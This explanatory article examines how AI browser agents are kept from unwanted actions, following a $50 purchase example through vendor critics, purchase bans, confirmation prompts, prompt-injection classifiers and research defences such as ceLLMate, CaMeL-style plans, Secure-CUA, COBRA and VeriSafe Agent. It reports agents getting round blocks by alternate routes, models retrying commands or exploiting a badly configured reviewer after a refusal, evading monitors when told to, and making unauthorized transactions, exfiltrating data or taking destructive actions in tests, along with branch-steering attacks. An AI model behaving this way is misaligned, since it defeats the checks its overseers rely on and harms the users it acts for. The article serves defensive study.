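Limits on sites and accounts don't determine which clicks are safe, so the vendors use AI models to judge that. After the main model chooses an action, Google's User Alignment Critic approves or rejects it. The critic receives the user's goal and metadata about the action, but no unfiltered web content. Parker concedes that the critic "has less context", but argues that it also has a simpler job.

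Suppose the user asks for a T-shirt costing no more than $50, and the agent proposes to click "Place order". If the metadata omits the total, the critic can establish only that placing an order fits a shopping task. If the metadata includes the total, the critic sees $47, a figure taken from the page. In both cases, the metadata leaves out the $6 that the shop will add for shipping, bringing the charge to $53.

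Anthropic, by contrast, gives its check access to the latest screenshot. In automatic mode, the default when Claude in Chrome runs as a session of Anthropic's Cowork product, this check examines every action for risk and hidden instructions. It can compare the displayed price with the user's limit, but the screenshot may also show the planted review that misled the agent. Neither company has published a comparison of the two designs.

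Reviewing models need some notion of what counts as risky. *WebGuard* (2025) supplies one with a dataset in which people labelled individual actions on 193 websites in 22 domains. Earlier datasets mostly used simulated sites or labelled whole tasks. The labels have three levels, based on the action's consequences. The lowest, "safe", covers actions that have trivial effects, leave the site's state unchanged, and can be undone immediately, such as using a search bar or typing a review without submitting it.

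Labels for individual actions suit a guardrail much better than one label for a whole shopping trip, because only one or two clicks in the trip spend money. But the annotators judged from what the site showed, so they may have labelled typing as safe even on a site that saves drafts automatically. A model that reproduced the labels perfectly would repeat such mistakes.

### A ban on purchases

Anthropic's ban on purchases is the strictest rule in any of the three products, and Anthropic says it applies in every permission mode. In the example, the ban satisfies the $50 rule because the agent places no order, and the user has to click the final button to place one.

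The ban works only if something recognizes the click as a purchase. A "Place order" button is easy to recognize, but a "Check out" button is harder when the customer has express checkout, because clicking it places the order immediately. Anthropic does not explain in its guide how it enforces the ban. In "Skip all approvals" mode, according to the same guide, nothing checks Claude's actions automatically, so the ban presumably depends on Claude obeying it.

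Some other prohibitions on the list would be even harder to enforce from outside the model, such as the one on "completing instructions from emails or web content". A browser can't test for this, because the difference between following an instruction and using information lies in why the agent acted. An agent might click "Unsubscribe" because the user asked it to or because of a sentence in the email.

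Classifiers for prompt injection try to catch this case by looking for injected instructions in the content the agent reads. Chrome runs its classifier on every page the agent sees, in parallel with the main model, and blocks actions based on flagged content. Anthropic scans all untrusted content that enters Claude's context. These classifiers would not catch the shipping charge, because an honest shop that adds $6 at the last moment has injected no instructions.

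### What happens after a refusal

When Google's critic rejects an action, it returns feedback and the main model makes a new plan. After repeated failures, the agent can hand control back to the user. Claude similarly looks for a safer way to finish the task or asks the user. Continuing after a refusal makes these products more useful than ending the task would, but it also encourages the agent to look for a route that the check does not cover. When Meng and colleagues blocked direct navigation to a site, their agent went through a search engine instead.

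OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes two tests of how agents respond to being stopped. The first used Auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's coding agent in which a second model can refuse a command. Each run began just after a refusal. At maximum reasoning effort, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5 percent of runs, usually by retrying a similar command. In 0.3 percent of runs, it exploited gaps in a badly configured review system. GPT-6 Astra did not try to get around the refusal in any run.

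In the second test, the obstacle came from the environment, such as an access-denied error. Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. OpenAI built both tests after training Astra, so the improvement probably reflects more than practice on the same tasks. Most situations were low-stakes, and Astra was tested without the product's other safeguards. Still, a check that blocks one click but leaves an equivalent route open depends heavily on the agent giving up.

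OpenAI also runs a monitor for misaligned behaviour whenever an outside customer's agent uses tools with Astra. In tests where OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded.

### Asking the user

For the most serious actions, vendors leave the decision to a person. Chrome asks the user before the agent opens a site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical services, and before it signs in with a saved password. The browser can recognize both situations from information it already has. Purchases, payments and messages are harder to recognize, and in 2025 Parker wrote only that the agent "will try to pause" before them. In 2026, Berschadski described a stricter rule, with Chrome "requiring explicit human approval before any high-stakes action is committed". To enforce that rule, the browser must first determine that an action is high-stakes.

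A request for user approval also can't include information that is missing from the page. If the checkout page shows $47 and the shop later charges $53, the user has at best approved $47. Unlike a program that only has the page, the user may know from experience that the shop adds shipping late.

Asking the user for confirmation can make stale observations worse. A cloud browser task can continue after the user has closed the computer, so a request for approval may wait for hours, and the price can change in that time. The agent needs to read the page again after the approval, or it will act on a page that may no longer exist. Chrome can instead let the user take over and complete the purchase, which avoids this problem because the user sees the current page and clicks the button directly.

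The Atlas agent relied on user supervision instead, pausing on certain sensitive sites, such as those of financial institutions, to make sure the user was watching. A watching user can stop a mistaken series of steps but has little chance of stopping a single click in time.

People also stop reading prompts when they see too many of them, a problem known as confirmation fatigue. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats human error as a weakness that a good design must anticipate, since a user may not understand a prompt and may approve a harmful program. The paper analyses eleven real attacks on agents and classes two as involving this weakness.

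A task of 50 clicks could require 50 approvals in Anthropic's manual mode. Users can avoid most of them by choosing "Allow all for this website", but this also removes most of the protection on that site. Automatic mode asks for approval only when the action check finds something suspicious. With fewer prompts, users are less likely to approve them carelessly, but they are not asked about harmful actions that the check misses.

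None of the three companies states in its guidance how often users approve harmful actions. A company could measure this by mixing staged harmful requests into ordinary sessions and counting the approvals. Until someone publishes such figures, the value of confirmation prompts in daily use is mostly a matter of opinion.

### Unauthorized actions in OpenAI's tests

OpenAI's September 2026 system card provides better evidence on how often agents fail to ask for approval. OpenAI tested agents in realistic workplace applications, including email, web browsing and sales software. The tasks were deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI ran them with and without its confirmation policy, the instructions on when the model must pause for approval. Users get the policy by default.

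| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

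For Sol, the policy cut unauthorized transactions by about four fifths. Astra needed it less because OpenAI had also trained the model to be careful with consequential actions. Astra exfiltrated data slightly more often with the policy than without it, which may be due to chance.

The 4.3 percent figure is the most relevant to an order button. An agent explicitly instructed to ask first still made unauthorized transactions about 1 time in 23. Ordinary shopping is much easier than these tests, so the rate in daily use should be far lower. But the policy is text that the model reads and can misapply. An external rule that blocked every payment request until the user approved it would not have this weakness, if the rule could identify payment requests.

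### What prompt-injection rates measure

Vendors now report much lower success rates for prompt injection attacks. When Anthropic first previewed its Chrome extension, it tested 123 cases in 29 attack scenarios. According to Geekflare's *Anthropic Launches Claude for Chrome in Research Preview*, 23.6 percent of the attacks succeeded without safeguards and 11.2 percent with them. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a rate below 0.08 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 with the current safeguards, on an internal test that combines attack techniques known to be effective. The two tests differ, so the figures do not show exactly how much Claude improved, but the change of test is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

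OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 percent of attempts on its internal test of instructions hidden in third-party content, up from 96.23 percent. The model seems to have been less resistant to 1,810 attacks selected by the security company Gray Swan, which covered coding, tool use and computer use. Those attacks had an estimated success rate of 8.5 percent, down from 27.0 percent for Sol.

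Much of the difference comes from how the two tests count. The internal figure is an average over single queries. The Gray Swan figure is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts at the same scenario succeeds. If each attempt had the same independent chance p, then

*1 − (1 − p)¹⁵ = 0.085,*

which gives p ≈ 0.006, or about 0.6 percent. That is much closer to the internal figure of 0.21 percent.

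The assumption of equal chances is doubtful, however. An average of 8.5 percent could mean that every scenario is slightly vulnerable, or that about one in twelve fails almost every time and the rest are safe. The second case is worse for users because an attacker who finds a weak scenario can exploit it repeatedly.

Small attack success rates also add up across users. If 10,000 agents read the same planted product review and 0.08 percent of them obeyed it, the attacker would succeed 8 times. Google uses these rates to decide which engineering changes help, but Parker doesn't give Chrome's rate.

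### Do the layers lower the risk enough?

Google's case for its design is that an attacker has to defeat several defences in turn. Parker describes a mix of deterministic and probabilistic layers meant to make attacks "difficult and costly". If one planted instruction in 100 gets past the classifier, and the critic then misses one in 10 of the resulting harmful actions, one attempt in 1,000 gets through both. Google can also send out fixes quickly through Chrome's automatic updates, and it pays up to $20,000 to people who break its security boundaries.

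Multiplying the rates is valid only if the layers fail independently. Google has some reason to expect its critic to do so, because an attacker's text can influence the critic only through the action that the main model proposes. A second model that read the same page would be easier to fool with the same words. But Google built the critic with Gemini, so the critic may share some of the main model's misjudgements.

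The layers are not independent in the $50 example. The shop is a permitted site, placing an order matches the user's goal, the page contains no malicious instruction, and the user approves $47. The checks all pass because none of them has the final price.

Critics object more strongly to the claims about attackers. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that attackers repeatedly got past defences built into computer vision models, and reports that they have done the same to language models with little extra effort. The paper conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. It proposes treating the model as untrusted, as an operating system treats a program, and enforcing the rules outside the model.

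The disagreement is partly about what a test can establish. Let p(x) be the probability that attack x succeeds. A benchmark with a fixed set X of n attacks measures the average

*(1/n) Σ p(x), over all x in X.*

An attacker who can observe failures and try again looks for the largest p(x) among all possible attacks. A low average over X does not limit that maximum, because the best attack may not be in X. Anthropic measured its 0.08 percent on known techniques. It warns on the same page that new attacks may fall outside its evaluations and that "the risk is not zero".

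Besides running fixed lists of attacks, Anthropic has people continuously looking for new ones, and OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red. These tests resemble an adaptive opponent more closely, so good results on them are stronger evidence. But OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, so part of the 99.79 percent may reflect training on that style of attack. And even when a search finds no attack, a different attacker or one with more resources might find one.

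In December 2025, before most of these results, security researchers told Fortune (2025) that it was unclear whether the benefits of AI browsers justified the risk. George Chalhoub of University College London said that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions". The later figures weaken the case against using agents for low-value tasks. An attack success rate below one in a thousand, combined with a pause before most payments, may be acceptable to someone buying T-shirts, who can usually return them. The figures are much less reassuring for someone whose email account an attacker would spend weeks trying to break into, and Anthropic advises against using Claude in Chrome to manage financial accounts or handle legal documents.

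Enforcing rules outside the model would require a written policy precise enough for a program to apply, which the vendors' heuristics do not need. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. An agent's task changes with every request, so someone or something has to translate each request into a policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes verifying these policies formally, but acknowledges that checking whether a policy captures what the user meant is an open research problem.

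## Enforcing rules on plans and network requests instead of clicks

Limits on sites and accounts are deterministic, but they treat an order and a cancellation on the same site alike. Researchers have developed two ways to set finer limits without modelling the page. One is to check each network request as it leaves the browser, whichever click caused it. The other is to make the agent commit to a plan before it reads the page, so that text on the page cannot add steps. Both give guarantees that hold even if an attacker fools the model that reads the page. But they cover requests and steps, and someone still has to connect those to what the user cares about, such as the amount charged.

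### Why rules about clicks are brittle

Meng and colleagues barred an agent, whose task was to get the top five stories on Hacker News, from opening the site directly. The agent noted that a security policy had blocked the site and that it needed "to find an alternative approach", and it went through a search engine instead. The experiment involved no attacker, and the agent got around the rule just by trying to finish its task.

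Every route to Hacker News ends with the browser sending the site a request, so a single check on that request covers them all. This is why ceLLMate works at the level of HTTP. Requests also have a more stable meaning than clicks. On GitLab, a site for managing software projects, a POST request to a certain address adds a login key to the user's account, wherever the button is on the screen.

### How ceLLMate names requests

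A site's developers know what each request does, but outsiders often don't. Meng and colleagues therefore propose that developers publish an agent sitemap, a list that matches requests to named actions. They compare it to robots.txt, a site's file of instructions for web crawlers. The table shows part of their example for Amazon, with shortened addresses.

| Request | Action | Policy | Decision |
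|---|---|---|---|
| GET /gp/cart/view.html | ViewCart | view_shopping_cart | Allow |
| POST /cart | UpdateCart | update_shopping_cart | Allow |
| POST /checkout/…/place-order | PlaceOrder | purchase_amount_leq | Allow if the total is within a limit |

The prototype is a Chrome extension that intercepts every HTTP request from the agent's session, looks up the matching decision and allows or blocks the request. Building the check into the browser itself would give the strongest guarantee, but would require a browser maker's help or a modified browser. An extension is easy to install, but its guarantee holds only if no other extension interferes with requests.

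A proxy that checks requests outside the browser may have less information. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) describes a system whose proxy passes on only a request's destination and the top-level fields of its data. If a shop put the price inside a field called "order", a rule about prices would not receive it as a separate value.

### Choosing policies for a task

Few users would write such policies themselves, so ceLLMate has a language model select them from a list that trusted people, such as the site's developers, wrote in advance. The model identifies the sites the task names, then picks the smallest set of policies the task needs on each site and fills in values such as the $50 limit. It receives only the user's request and the policy descriptions, so text planted on a web page cannot influence the choice. If the request names no site, ceLLMate grants no permissions.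 Otherwise, the user reviews the policies and values in a dialog, which then stay fixed until the user changes them.

Meng and colleagues tested this step with three models on 209 tasks from retail, travel and software-development sites. Each model chose exactly the right policies in more than 94 percent of tasks in each category. Values were harder to get right, and on 32 retail tasks that needed them, the models got both the policies and the values right in 81 to 97 percent of cases. A common error was to leave out a value, such as a quantity. Another was to confuse a wishlist with a shopping basket because the task mentioned a price.

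The user's confirmation matters more here than in the vendors' products because the user approves the rules once instead of approving each click, so a user who skims the dialog could approve an overly broad policy for the whole task.

### The $50 order as a request

Suppose the user asks the agent to check out on Amazon if the total is at most $50. The user confirms purchase_amount_leq with a limit of 50, and the agent opens the basket, which shows $47. When the agent clicks the order button, the extension identifies the outgoing request as PlaceOrder and compares the total with the limit. This check doesn't depend on where the button was or which handlers ran.

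The extension needs the order total, which Amazon's order request does not contain. The sitemap therefore specifies which element of the checkout page displays the total, and the extension monitors that element. It also has to store the value, because the browser discards the page before sending the order.

The stored value can be out of date. If the agent changes the quantity from one to two and orders immediately, the extension may still have $47 when the total is $94. Amazon prevents this by disabling its checkout button until the total updates, but other sites may not. As a stopgap, Meng and colleagues slow down rapid state-changing actions with a small program between the agent and the browser. This gives the page time to update, which makes a stale value less likely but still possible.

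Meng and colleagues also point out that an agent could place two $49 orders without breaking the limit. To prevent this, ceLLMate can count matching requests and refuse any beyond a set number. This can also prevent a duplicate order when a reply gets lost, because the first order counts whether or not it reached the site. However, it can also stop the agent from retrying an order that failed.

According to Meng and colleagues, ceLLMate stops attacks that manipulate the interface, including TOCTOU attacks, because it never relies on the interface to interpret actions. This is true for recognizing that an order is being placed, but the amount still comes from the page, so the check misses any shipping the shop adds later.

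### What the tests covered

WASP, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks on web agents, includes two harmless GitLab tasks, commenting on an issue and upvoting it. When Meng and colleagues replicated the benchmark, its attacks succeeded less than 17 percent of the time against every model tested, which makes it a weak test of a defence. They therefore assumed the attacker had already taken over the agent, and wrote 12 scripts that directly carried out the attacker's goals, such as deleting a project or creating an access token. ceLLMate blocked all 12 with only the policies for reading and writing issues active.

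This is strong evidence that the enforcement works, because the result did not depend on the agent resisting the attacks. But every attack tested needed an action that the policy did not permit. ceLLMate would not stop a hijacked agent from posting an abusive comment, since the policy allows comments and the extension does not check their content.

A later system, COBRA, gives a better idea of how much the sitemap contributes. It combines a modified version of ceLLMate's request check with a fixed plan. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) tested it against 21 WASP attacks on GitLab and a Reddit-like forum. When they restricted the agent only by site, much as Chrome does, COBRA blocked the five attacks that involved another site, but 14 attacks within a permitted site succeeded. With sitemaps, it blocked all 19 of these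 attacks. The other two depended on the meaning of text in a permitted request, which neither version could check.

ceLLMate adds little delay. A series of 11 page loads on GitLab took 13.93 seconds without it, 14.94 seconds with a sitemap of 100 entries (7.25 percent longer) and 16.02 seconds with 300 entries (15 percent longer). Writing the sitemap is a larger burden. Meng and colleagues manually mapped 51 GitLab endpoints, the addresses at which its server accepts particular requests.

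### Is a sitemap a formal model?

A sitemap alone is less than a formal model. It provides a set of actions A with meaningful names, but no transition relation T, because it does not define what PlaceOrder does to the shop's records. Combined with a policy, however, it gives a small transition system. For the $50 rule, the state is a pair (n, v), where n is the number of PlaceOrder requests the browser has sent and v is the last total the extension recorded:

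*PlaceOrder is allowed in state (n, v) if and only if n = 0 and v ≤ 50. Sending it changes n to 1.*

It follows that n ≤ 1 is an invariant, because n starts at 0 and only an allowed PlaceOrder request can raise it. If the extension works correctly, this holds for every page, script and agent. But it is a fact about requests. To conclude that the shop charges the customer at most $50, one also has to assume that:

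1. every request that can place an order matches the PlaceOrder entry;
2. v is the amount the shop will charge;
3. one PlaceOrder request creates at most one order.

These are claims about the server, and the sitemap's author asserts them without proof. A sitemap with a policy therefore models outgoing requests formally but describes what the server does with them only informally. This is still useful, because a shop's developers can check the description against their own code, which the agent's user cannot do.

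The first assumption is the easiest to break. Suppose "express checkout" sends a different request from the normal order button, and the sitemap's author left it out. ceLLMate does not restrict requests missing from the sitemap, so the order goes through. The same happens if a shop sends orders through WebSocket, because Meng and colleagues leave support for those messages to future work.

COBRA treats the sitemap as a closed list and rejects any request that the plan did not select from it. If the sitemap omits an express checkout, an order placed through it is blocked instead of going through unchecked. This is much safer, but it makes gaps in the sitemap cause users more trouble. Zingrillo and colleagues built a crawler, MESA, that drafts sitemaps. Its drafts contained every operation needed for 18 of 25 tasks on ordinary websites. Closing the list also does not help if an entry is wrong,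 for example if a request labelled "save address" also places an order.

Sitemaps also need upkeep. *AC4A* (2026) describes an access-control system for agents that uses similar hand-written mappings from page elements and server requests to permissions. Its developers wrote a working mapping for Outlook Calendar without Microsoft's help, but warn that changes to a page can make a mapping outdated. They call this work the system's "most significant practical limitation". COBRA asks the user to approve a sitemap again if its text changes, but this does not detect when a site changes its server without updating the sitemap.

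### Where the data came from

ceLLMate also does not track where the contents of a request came from. If the agent may read private messages and post comments, a planted instruction could make it copy a message into a comment, and both requests would be within the policy.

Even a request that only reads can send data out in its address. *Flowsh* (2026), which presents a command-line tool that controls what information agents may send, therefore counts every GET request as a possible effect. It gives the example of OpenAI agents that were allowed only to read the web but wrote to a public wiki.

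*SPIDES* (2026) addresses this gap for browser agents by labelling the parts of each page as trusted or untrusted. An attacker's text stays out of the agent's context until the agent asks to see it. Every consequential action and its details must come only from trusted data, unless a person approves an exception. The guarantee holds without a model of the page's scripts, but only if the labels are correct. If someone marks a field that customers can edit as trusted, an attacker can write text there that counts as trusted data.

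### Fixing the plan before reading the page

Another way to keep planted text from directing the agent is to finish planning before the agent reads any of it. CaMeL, a 2025 design, does this for agents that call named tools such as "send email". *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to agents that work by clicking.

Their system uses two models. The planner receives the user's request but never sees the screen, and writes a complete program for the task. The perception model looks at the screen and answers the program's questions, such as where a button is, but cannot change the program. For the order, the program might be:

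1. Open the basket and ask for the total.
2. If the total is at most $50, ask for the position of "Place order" and click there.
3. Otherwise, stop and tell the user.

Even if a product review contains an instruction to add a second item, the program has no step for doing so. Foerster and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent's possible actions, their order and the conditions for choosing between them all come from a plan based on the user's request. The guarantee doesn't require a sitemap or a page model, and it also works for desktop programs, which often send no HTTP requests that a system like ceLLMate could check. It assumes that the software isolates the planner from the screen, and it doesn't ensure that the plan is good.

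### What a blind planner can do

A planner that cannot see the screen must prepare for whatever might appear, such as a sign-in page or a browser that is not open yet. On average, Foerster and colleagues' plans had 213 lines of code, 41 function calls and 40 branches. CaMeL's plans for agents with named tools had about 52 lines, 5 calls and 4 branches. Roughly half the steps in Foerster and colleagues' plans were fallbacks that a given run never used.

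Some tasks are impossible to plan this way. If a user asks the agent to follow the instructions in an email, the steps depend on the email's contents, which the design forbids the planner from reading.

Without the defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 automatically scored tasks on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. With it, single attempts at these tasks succeeded 28.4 percent of the time, and 56.9 percent of the tasks succeeded at least once in five attempts. The five-attempt figure is encouraging for tasks that are safe to repeat, but less relevant to shopping, where several attempts might place several orders.

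A newer comparison is less favourable. Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CUA*, tested three recent models on 400 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites. Undefended agents succeeded 55.12 percent of the time, compared with 13.17 percent for agents using the adapted CaMeL. The benchmarks differ, but it seems clear that committing to a whole plan in advance still makes an agent much less useful.

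### When the interface itself misleads

A fixed plan also leaves the agent dependent on the perception model's output. If something on the page causes that model to get the price wrong or confuse one control with another, the program can take the wrong branch or click the wrong thing. Foerster and colleagues call the first problem branch steering, in which an attacker influences which of the planned steps the agent takes without adding any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the same limit for multi-agent systems, where untrusted data can still select among planned branches but cannot create new ones.

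How much this matters depends on the plan. If every branch is harmless, taking the wrong one only wastes time. But one branch of the $50 plan places an order, and a false answer about the total is enough to trigger it.

Foerster and colleagues tried two kinds of cross-check, one that compared the screenshot with the page's structure and one that had a second model review the first one's answer. Their attacks got past both, and making the checks stricter caused more false alarms on ordinary pages. Choudhary and colleagues found a related problem with clicks. On a test forum, they made the adapted CaMeL vote on the wrong post in four of five runs without changing the program or the branch it took.

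### Planning one step at a time

Choudhary and colleagues' own system, Secure-CUA, lets the planner see the screen, but only after software has masked the untrusted parts, such as reviews and advertisements. The planner writes a short program for the next action alone. If the program needs something from a masked part, it asks a separate model a question that it fixed in advance. Let T be the trusted part of the screen and U the untrusted part. The next action then has the form:

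*action = f(T, g(U))*

Here g determines what the program may learn from the untrusted part, and f determines how it may use the answer. The planner must choose both before anything from U is available. Suppose the user wants a T-shirt only if its reviewers give it at least four stars on average. g returns the average rating, and f places the order only if that rating is four or more. The reviews can affect the order only through that number. A second model finds the button on the masked screen, so a review cannot mislead it about where to click.

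Choudhary and colleagues prove that untrusted content can influence the agent's actions only in the ways that f and g permit, in a run of any finite length. The proof represents the application as a transition system but does not specify its transitions, so nobody has to model the page. Instead, it assumes that every part an attacker controls is labelled "untrusted", that the software executes only approved commands, and that clicks reach their intended targets. The researchers wrote the labelling rules by hand for each site.

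*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) presents a similar design in which answers about masked content must be numbers, dates, yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list, so they cannot contain a written instruction. Secure-CUA also allows text, but the planner never sees it, and the software can only type it into a field or return it to the user.

Secure-CUA completed 53.55 percent of the WebArena tasks, almost as many as the undefended agents, but took about three times as long. This is good evidence that protecting an agent against planted instructions does not have to make it much less capable. The theorem does not help with the $50 rule. If the shop's own page shows $47 and the shop charges $53, the agent has broken the rule even though no untrusted content influenced the purchase.

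### Checking the plan and the requests together

COBRA combines the two approaches by attaching limits to each branch of a fixed plan. Before the agent reads the page, the planner lists which sites, requests and values each branch may use, and a proxy enforces the list. If a branch permits a request with $40 in its price field, the proxy blocks the same request with $80, regardless of the perception model's output.

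Zingrillo and colleagues tested this on their own benchmark of misleading interfaces. Attacks succeeded in 65 of 74 cases against the adapted CaMeL and in none of 199 cases against COBRA. However, the same team designed the attacks and the defence, and the defence depends on the planner writing correct limits. When the researchers compared 30 sets of limits with ones they had written by hand, 28 were right, one was too strict and one let an unauthorized action through. COBRA also reduced Claude Sonnet 5's completion rate on 361 computer tasks, with up to five attempts each, from 51.0 percent to 38.8 percent.

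COBRA cannot reliably enforce the $50 rule on a shop whose order request contains only item numbers. Zingrillo and colleagues say the system then has to read the price from the screen, where it may mistake a price in an advertisement or a review for the shop's price. ceLLMate avoids most of that confusion by monitoring a fixed page element, but the shop may still charge a different amount from the one shown there.

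COBRA also does not count repeated requests. A plan may include a second way to place an order in case the first seems to fail. If the first order went through but its confirmation was lost, the agent could buy the item twice. Zingrillo and colleagues did not test this case. ceLLMate's counter would prevent the second order if the sitemap labels the requests from both routes as PlaceOrder.

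## Interfaces whose developers declare what actions do

In an agent sitemap, a site's developers name the requests its pages send. Other proposals have developers declare which data an action changes, or offer agents named functions to call instead of buttons to click. A checker could then test a rule about orders and totals directly. But most sites declare nothing, and where developers do declare what actions do, the code may not match.

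### How VeriSafe Agent checks a tap

VeriSafe Agent checks the actions of AI agents that operate phone apps. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification*, developed it at KAIST and two other South Korean universities. It relies on work that an app's developers do in advance:

- They declare the state variables that matter, in groups such as RestaurantInfo and ReserveInfo. Each variable has a type, such as text, number, date or time. A group takes about 5 to 10 lines of code.
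- They attach an expected update to each important click handler. When the agent taps the button, a wrapper around the handler sends this update to the checker. The handler's own code runs only once the checker lets the tap through.

Researchers build transition graphs for Android apps with software that analyses the apps' code. Lee and colleagues argue that developers can describe an app's states far more precisely than this software can.

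When the user gives an instruction, a language model translates it into Horn clauses, which are rules of the form

*p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ … ∧ pₙ → o*

The symbol ∧ means "and". In ordinary logic, the rule means that the conditions p₁ to pₙ are enough for the objective o. VeriSafe Agent also treats them as necessary, so o must not be carried out until all of them are true. The conditions may use only variables that the developers declared. Software rejects clauses with type errors, such as one that compares a restaurant's name with the number 100. A second model then translates the clauses back into English, and a third compares that translation with the original instruction.

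The language models do this once per task. After that, checking an action only means evaluating the rules, so long tasks take little more checking time than short ones.

### Reserving a table before 7 PM

In the researchers' main example, the user asks the agent to reserve restaurant R before 7 PM, and to do nothing if it is not available then. The translation has three rules:

1. *name = R ∧ date = today ∧ time < 19:00 ∧ available = true → Reserve*
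2. *Reserve ∧ success = true → Done*
3. *name = R ∧ date = today ∧ time < 19:00 ∧ available ≠ true → Done*

Every variable starts out undefined, and any condition on an undefined variable counts as false. The agent therefore can't use rule 3 to give up before the app has shown whether a table is free. A successful run looks like this:

| Agent's action | Update | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
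| Searches for R | name = R | The first condition is true |
| Picks 18:00 today, and the app shows a free table | date = today, time = 18:00, available = true | All the conditions of rule 1 are true |
| Taps "Reserve" | None needed | The app's own code runs |
| Waits for confirmation | success = true | Rule 2 is satisfied and the task is done |

If the agent had picked 19:30, the checker would have blocked the tap on "Reserve" and named the condition that failed.

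The example also shows how a translation can change an instruction. The translation adds "today", which the user never said, and rule 3 counts the task as done as soon as one time before 7 PM turns out to be full. If 18:00 is full but 18:30 is free, the agent can stop after trying 18:00, although the user would probably have wanted the 18:30 table.

### Which actions get the strict check

A condition can be false even when the agent is acting correctly. An agent buying three apples may press "+" three times, and the condition "quantity = 3" is false after the first two presses. In such cases VeriSafe Agent only warns the agent, and allows the action if the agent repeats it. The checker enforces a whole rule only when the agent has flagged its own action as critical.

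This is a serious weakness, because the strict check depends on the program it is supposed to restrain. An agent might omit the flag by mistake or because of planted text. It could then tap "Reserve" a second time and get past the warning. It would be safer for developers to mark the critical handlers.

### How well it worked

Lee and colleagues tested VeriSafe Agent on 300 instructions for 18 widely used apps. Each instruction came with a sequence of actions, which was correct in half the cases. In the other half, the researchers had changed a detail of the instruction, such as "top-selling books" to "newly released books", so that the same actions were wrong.

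VeriSafe Agent correctly classified between 94.3 and 98.33 percent of the cases. The higher figure is for a version that could reuse conditions from earlier successful translations. That version rejected four of the correct sequences (2.7 percent) and accepted one of the wrong ones (0.7 percent).

The researchers also tested a phone agent on 25 harder tasks. It completed 10 unaided and 19 with VeriSafe Agent's feedback, or 23 with the reusable conditions. Feedback from language models that reviewed each action didn't help the agent complete any of the tasks it had failed. However, the agent and the reviewers all ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models would probably review actions better.

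The accuracy figures are weak evidence about declarations written by real developers. The apps were commercial products whose code the researchers did not have, so they annotated the screens by hand. The test therefore could not detect a handler whose behavior differed from its declared update. The errors were also artificial, and an agent's own mistakes may be harder to recognize than a swapped detail.

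### What the logic guarantees

Only part of VeriSafe Agent's protection comes from logic:

| What the user needs | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| A flagged action runs only if every condition of its rule is true | Logic, provided the checker itself has no bugs |
| The rules express the instruction | A language model's translation, which two other models check |
| The agent flags every critical action | The agent |
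| The variables have the right values | The developers' declarations |
| The tap does what the declared update describes | The developers' care, since no program compares the two |
| Two pieces of text mean the same thing | A similarity score |

The last row covers texts such as "Jan 01" and "January 1st", which are written differently but mean the same date. VeriSafe Agent turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding and measures how closely the two lists align. A score of at least 0.7 counts as a match, a threshold the researchers chose by experiment. The names of two branches of one restaurant chain might well score above it, even though they are different places.

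For the order with a $50 limit, a shop's app could declare the total when the agent taps "Place order", and the checker would block the tap if that total were $53. But if the server adds the $6 for shipping after the tap, the app can only declare the old total of $47, which the checker would allow. VeriSafe Agent lets developers update a variable after a network reply arrives, but by then the order has been placed.

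### Functions instead of buttons

*Web Verbs* (Jiang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that websites offer agents a library of typed functions. The function get_direction, for instance, takes a starting point and a destination as text and returns a travel time, a distance and a route. Its code may call the site's server directly or operate the page with a script. An agent writes a short program that combines such functions instead of navigating the page itself.

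One test task was to furnish a flat for at most $1,000, with one item from each of seven categories and the best possible ratings. The search functions returned prices and ratings as separate values, so an agent calling them could write a loop that compared combinations of items and skipped any over budget. A browser agent picked items one at a time until it had spent too much, and left some categories empty.

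Agents with these functions completed all 100 tasks in the researchers' benchmark. Two ordinary browser agents failed some of ten simpler tasks and took 2.7 to 8.3 times as long on the ones they finished. The results are good evidence that agents benefit from such functions, but the researchers wrote the functions for all 13 websites themselves, so the results don't show whether website owners would write them.

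### What a type leaves out

A function's type specifies what kind of data goes in and what kind comes out, but not what the function does. The Web Verbs library includes deleteList, which takes one piece of text and returns true or false. According to its description, it deletes every saved Google Maps list whose name contains that text. An agent that calls deleteList("Anchorage") to remove a list named "Anchorage" would also delete one named "Anchorage restaurants". A type checker would accept this call, and it would also accept the function's code if it deleted every list in the account.

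A contract adds the missing part. It can take the same {P} C {Q} form as the proofs about DOM scripts. A shop could offer this one:

*{the basket is not empty} place_order(max_total) {at most one new order exists, and its amount is at most max_total}*

If the agent has not ordered anything yet, a checker could allow this call whenever max_total is 50 or less. The contract limits the possible successor states in T, so the checker would not need to know what the page's scripts do or how the shop calculates shipping. The check is sound as long as the shop keeps to the contract.

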